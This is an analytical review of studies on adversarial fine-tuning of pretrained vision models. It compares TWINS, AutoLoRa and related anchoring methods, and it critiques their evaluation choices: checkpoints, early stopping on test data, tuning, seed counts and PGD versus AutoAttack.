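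Limiting which weights can change also has no consistent effect on clean and robust accuracy. *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (2024) offers a matched comparison with ViT-B on CIFAR-10. Full adversarial fine-tuning reached 87.22% clean accuracy and 48.55% under AutoAttack, while LoRA reached 87.87% and 47.25%, which looks like a small trade of robustness for clean accuracy. With MART, a loss that puts more weight on images the network classifies with low confidence, LoRA instead lowered clean accuracy from 83.45% to 82.44% and left robust accuracy unchanged.

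Liu and colleagues kept the TRADES setting β at 6. Running each method at several values of β would give a better comparison than single networks do, because it would show how much clean accuracy each method reaches at the same accuracy under AutoAttack. An anchor would have a clear advantage if its curve of clean accuracy against AutoAttack accuracy stayed above that of well-tuned plain fine-tuning. The same test would show whether TWINS could match AutoLoRa's robustness with a higher β, and how much clean accuracy it would lose.

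Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, compared seven fine-tuning strategies on six datasets using a measure of this kind, the area under each strategy's Pareto frontier. The frontier is the line through the results that no other result beats on both accuracy and robustness. Training only the biases scored over 75% above average on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On Caltech-256 and CUB-200, a method that updates attention layers did better, at 57.5% and 34.6% above average. A test of anchors would therefore need harder datasets than CIFAR.

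### Does the anchor need a robust checkpoint?

Liu and colleagues considered robust pretraining essential and tested TWINS only from robust checkpoints. Xu and colleagues also tried a standard ResNet-18 and versions pretrained at four perturbation budgets, but still used a budget of 8/255 for fine-tuning and testing. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD, both in percent.

| Pretraining budget | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, TWINS | DTD, plain | DTD, TWINS |
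|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 30.62 / 13.33 | 57.16 / 26.24 | 23.94 / 7.23 | 25.70 / 8.72 |
| 1/255 | 55.37 / 26.33 | 60.06 / 27.67 | 47.13 / 23.62 | 45.48 / 20.32 |
| 2/255 | 57.03 / 28.28 | 61.88 / 28.33 | 48.78 / 25.32 | 49.52 / 24.15 |
| 4/255 | 58.55 / 30.08 | 63.03 / 30.37 | 47.86 / 23.49 | 49.07 / 24.87 |
| 8/255 | 59.78 / 31.44 | 62.51 / 31.83 | 47.39 / 25.48 | 47.73 / 25.16 |

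On CIFAR-100, TWINS from the standard checkpoint did about as well as plain fine-tuning from the 1/255 checkpoint, so the anchor made up for the lack of mild adversarial pretraining. It did not do so on DTD, where TWINS from the standard checkpoint reached 25.70% clean accuracy and plain fine-tuning from the 1/255 checkpoint reached 47.13%.

The amount of training data could explain the difference. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, which may be enough to learn robust features during fine-tuning. DTD has 2,760, so the network depends much more on the features already in the checkpoint.

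The mismatched learning rates could also explain the results, since TWINS had the higher rate on CIFAR-100 and the lower one on DTD. A less robust checkpoint needs larger changes to its features, which should favour whichever method has the higher rate. This fits the large gain on CIFAR-100 and the 1/255 checkpoint on DTD, where TWINS lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points and PGD accuracy by 3.3. It doesn't fit the standard checkpoint on DTD, where plain fine-tuning still did slightly worse than TWINS.

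The DTD results also suggest that TWINS may look somewhat better in the headline results than it would from other checkpoints. Both groups used the 4/255 checkpoint for those results, and it is the only robust one from which TWINS improved both clean and robust accuracy on DTD. Plain fine-tuning did unusually badly from that checkpoint, scoring 23.49% under PGD, compared with 25.32% from the 2/255 checkpoint and 25.48% from the 8/255 one. Liu and colleagues saw the same dip on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, where plain fine-tuning scored 23.47% under AutoAttack from the 4/255 checkpoint but 25.79% and 27.71% from the 2/255 and 8/255 ones.

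Ngnawé and colleagues show that robust pretraining is not always necessary. With a gradually rising perturbation budget, a CLIP ConvNeXt that had no adversarial pretraining reached 90.90% clean accuracy and 74.10% robust accuracy on the car images at 4/255. A robust ConvNeXt, fine-tuned at the full budget throughout, reached 86.10% and 68.40%. But the robust checkpoint was still well ahead in robustness on the aircraft images (62.00% against 50.70%) and on Caltech-256 (67.11% against 52.68%).

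*A Guide to Robust Generalization* points the same way, though less strongly than its ranking suggests. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best configuration with a robust checkpoint ranked ninth out of 80. But only five of the 40 checkpoints were robust, and each was fine-tuned with two losses, so only ten configurations used a robust checkpoint. If robust pretraining made no difference, the best of those ten would rank about seventh on average. Ninth place is therefore evidence against a large advantage from robust pretraining, but it isn't evidence that robust pretraining does harm.

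Liu and colleagues were closer to correct for the case they studied, a ResNet with a small downstream dataset. When Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50 on CUB-200 at 8/255, the gradual budget raised clean accuracy to 59.49%, but robust accuracy was only 8.68%. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, plain fine-tuning from a robust ResNet-50 reached 26.60% robust accuracy under PGD.

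An experiment that needs fairly little compute could separate the effects of data size and learning rate. It could cut the CIFAR-100 training set to 2,760 images and tune the learning rate separately for each method and checkpoint. If TWINS no longer greatly improved results from the standard checkpoint, the amount of data would be the likely reason. If plain fine-tuning matched TWINS on the full dataset with a suitable learning rate, much of the 26.5-point gain would have come from the choice of learning rate. The experiment should report AutoAttack accuracy, since Xu and colleagues give only PGD accuracy for this comparison.

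### Stopping on the test images

Xu and colleagues set aside 5% of the training images for validation, and AutoLoRa uses them to adjust its learning rate. However, they reported each method's results from the epoch with its highest PGD accuracy on the test images. Taking the best of up to 60 noisy measurements slightly inflates every method's PGD accuracy.

Stopping at peak robust accuracy probably doesn't help every method equally. Plain fine-tuning suffers more from robust overfitting than TWINS does, so it gains more from stopping then. If anything, this rule puts TWINS at a disadvantage on robustness. But the rule might favour TWINS on clean accuracy, which can keep rising after robust accuracy peaks, because a method that peaks early would have less time to improve on clean images.

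The TRADES results of Liu and colleagues give some idea of how much such choices matter. They used the same robust ResNet-50, and Xu and colleagues copied their learning rates, weight decay and λ. On four of the five datasets, Liu and colleagues report the final epoch's PGD accuracy for their cross-entropy runs, so they don't seem to have picked the best epoch. The table shows how many points TWINS gained over plain TRADES fine-tuning in each set of tests.

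| Dataset | Original tests, clean | Original tests, AutoAttack | Later tests, clean | Later tests, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.45 | +1.40 | +0.17 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | +3.96 | +1.89 | +2.27 | +0.11 |
| Caltech-256 | +1.42 | −1.62 | +2.63 | +0.10 |
| CUB-200 | +1.80 | +0.47 | +6.31 | +0.62 |
| Stanford Dogs | +0.59 | +1.31 | +0.96 | +1.68 |
| Average | +1.46 | +0.69 | +2.47 | +0.51 |

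The original and later tests agree fairly well on average but differ on individual datasets. On CUB-200, the gain was 1.8 points in the original tests and 6.3 in the later ones. On CIFAR-100, the gain in robust accuracy nearly vanished in the later tests, as one would expect if early stopping had removed the overfitting in plain fine-tuning. The datasets also weren't always identical. Liu and colleagues count 30,607 images in Caltech-256, while Xu and colleagues count 42,099.

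Saving a checkpoint after every epoch would show how much the stopping rule contributes, because the last epoch, the best validation epoch and the best test epoch could be compared without further training.

### Tuning can move results as much as an anchor does

Liu and colleagues chose their settings for ResNet-50. Xu and colleagues also used them for ResNet-18, while AutoLoRa adapted its learning rate to each network. Plain fine-tuning and TWINS may therefore have done worse on ResNet-18 than they would have with settings chosen for that network. This could be why TWINS gained so much more on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 than with ResNet-50.

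Xu and colleagues also ran TWINS with AutoLoRa's automatic learning rate, changing nothing else. On DTD with ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy by 2.10 points and lowered PGD accuracy by 1.31. Adding TWINS to plain fine-tuning had changed clean accuracy by 1.21 points and PGD accuracy by 1.38. On the other three datasets they tried, the automatic rate changed clean accuracy by less than a point.

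AutoLoRa also needs tuning, although Xu and colleagues call it parameter-free. With its low-rank branch at rank 4 instead of the default 8, its clean accuracy on DTD was 45.81%, two points below plain fine-tuning, and its PGD accuracy was 24.95%, level with TWINS.

The largest clean gain, on CUB-200, came from a TWINS run with λ = 3, which is not among the six values Liu and colleagues report searching. This setting also makes the total loss about four times as large as in plain fine-tuning, much like quadrupling the learning rate. A plain run at that higher rate would be a useful control. It probably wouldn't explain the whole gain, because Liu and colleagues tried tripling the rate for plain fine-tuning and preferred the lower one.

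Two research groups' results for plain fine-tuning can differ by more than the gain TWINS achieved from any robust checkpoint. Starting from a standard ResNet-50 at 8/255, Liu and colleagues reached 64.66% clean accuracy on Caltech-256, 53.30% on CUB-200 and 41.99% on Stanford Dogs. With the same architecture and budget, Ngnawé and colleagues reached 53.59%, 30.89% and 27.14%. The checkpoints, data splits and optimizers may differ, but gaps of 11 to 22 points make it risky to compare one group's anchor with another group's baseline.

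The remedy is to give every method the same number of tuning runs for each network, dataset and checkpoint. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tuned each of its 1,440 configurations separately, but it set the tuning budget by total compute rather than by number of runs, so slower networks had fewer trials.

### Three repeats are too few

Xu and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds and compared the methods using t-tests. AutoLoRa's advantage under AutoAttack was significant (p < 0.05) against both other methods in every row. Its clean accuracy was significantly lower than that of TWINS in four of nine cases. They didn't test TWINS against plain fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the anchor's own gain is significant.

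Some of the p-values are also hard to reconcile with the accuracies. On Caltech-256 with ResNet-50, AutoLoRa scored 47.82% under PGD and TWINS scored 47.79%, with a p-value of 0.0413. That gap is about one test image, since each image accounts for 0.028 points. For such a small difference to be statistically significant, runs with different seeds would have to agree to within about one image. In Liu and colleagues' repeated runs on the same dataset, accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.1 points. Perhaps the printed accuracies come from single runs and the tests compared something else.

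A rough calculation shows how many repeats are necessary. Across Liu and colleagues' five datasets, the standard deviation of robust accuracy between runs was about 0.8 points. With n runs of each method, the standard error of the difference on one dataset is

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With three runs of each method, the standard error is 0.65 points, which is larger than the half-point gain that TWINS seems to have under AutoAttack. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 points takes about 20 runs of each method on one dataset, or four on each of five datasets if only the average matters. Three runs are usually enough for clean accuracy because the gains are larger and the variation is smaller.

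### PGD and AutoAttack can disagree about which method is better

PGD overestimates robustness by different amounts for different methods, so it can hide differences between them. Xu and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning, TWINS and AutoLoRa using ResNet-50 on Stanford Dogs. All three scored between 24.87% and 25.32% under PGD, but under AutoAttack plain fine-tuning scored 12.73%, TWINS 14.41% and AutoLoRa 17.44%.

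The anchor can improve robustness under one of the two attacks and reduce it under the other. This happened in five of the ten comparisons that Liu and colleagues made between TWINS and its baseline, using five datasets and two loss functions. On CUB-200 with cross-entropy, TWINS gained 2.64 points under PGD and lost 0.49 under AutoAttack.

*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) attacks ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2 after fine-tuning them on clean images, but the attack was probably not working properly. The attack budgets range from 0.001 to 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same shade of grey, so accuracy on CIFAR-10 should fall to 10% or less. The lowest accuracy reported for ResNet-50 under PGD is 23.20%. Random noise also lowered DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17.24%,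 about the same as PGD's 17.60%. Even with a working attack, the evaluation could not show how anchors affect adversarial fine-tuning, because it doesn't include any.

Running AutoAttack on the full test set would settle most disagreements of this kind. Checking that an attack works takes little compute and involves raising the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches chance.

### Comparisons between different networks

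Hua and colleagues compare TWINS and AutoLoRa with their own method, which trains the head adversarially before fine-tuning the whole network. Over five datasets, their method averages 84.01% clean accuracy and 46.25% accuracy under PGD, compared with 74.38% and 36.41% for TWINS and 69.62% and 39.32% for AutoLoRa. But they copied the TWINS and AutoLoRa figures from the original papers, which used ResNet-50, while their own network was Swin-B, which has about three times as many parameters. Plain fine-tuning of Swin-B, with no anchor and a randomly initialized head, already averages 76.28% and 40.04%, which is better than TWINS on both measures.

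It is fairer to compare each method with its own baseline. The table lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD, both averaged over the same five datasets.

| Method | Network and loss | Baseline | With the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWINS, original tests | ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 72.20 / 35.11 | 74.38 / 36.41 | 2.2 / 1.3 |
| TWINS, later tests | ResNet-50, TRADES | 67.26 / 38.15 | 69.73 / 38.59 | 2.5 / 0.4 |
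| AutoLoRa | ResNet-50, TRADES baseline | 67.26 / 38.15 | 69.62 / 39.32 | 2.4 / 1.2 |
| Head trained first | Swin-B, cross-entropy | 76.28 / 40.04 | 84.01 / 46.25 | 7.7 / 6.2 |

In Xu and colleagues' matched runs, TWINS and AutoLoRa differ by 0.1 points of clean accuracy on these five datasets. TWINS is almost five points ahead in Hua and colleagues' list, but nearly all of that gap comes from comparing a cross-entropy result with one from a TRADES-style loss.

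Training the head first still gives the largest gain, but excluding Stanford Dogs reduces it to 3.2 points in clean accuracy and 2.6 under PGD. Averaged over four fine-tuning methods, a trained head raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44, but a caption by Hua and colleagues swaps the two numbers.

Their evaluation is more careful in one respect, since they chose the final epoch using separate validation images. However, their average under AutoAttack mixes two budgets, 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for the other three, so it isn't comparable to results that use 8/255 throughout.

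Testing whether a trained head helps more than TWINS would require running both on the same robust ResNet-50 and data splits. A third run could combine them. If the trained head already prevents most of the early damage to the checkpoint, TWINS should add little in the combined run.

### A common test of weights and statistics

None of these benchmarks includes a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, and the clearest test of such a penalty under attack used text instead of images. Liu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a common test, which led them to develop TWINS. They compared TWINS with a penalty on feature distance and with a third kind of anchor, which keeps training on selected ImageNet images alongside the new task. On CIFAR-10, adding the ImageNet images improved neither clean nor robust accuracy. On Caltech-256, it slightly raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness,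 much as the feature penalty did. TWINS did better than both, but Liu and colleagues were proposing it, and they didn't test L2-SP or EWC.

The missing experiment can be run with existing methods. A fair version would fine-tune one robust and one standard ResNet-50, each with no anchor, with L2-SP, with TWINS, and with both L2-SP and TWINS. It should also include TWINS with warm-up, which separates the benefit of fixed statistics from that of the pretraining images.

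L2-SP is simpler than TWINS and would also work on transformers, so if it kept as much clean accuracy at the same robustness, there would be little reason to maintain a second set of normalization statistics. If combining the two worked better than either alone, they would probably be preserving different parts of the pretrained model.
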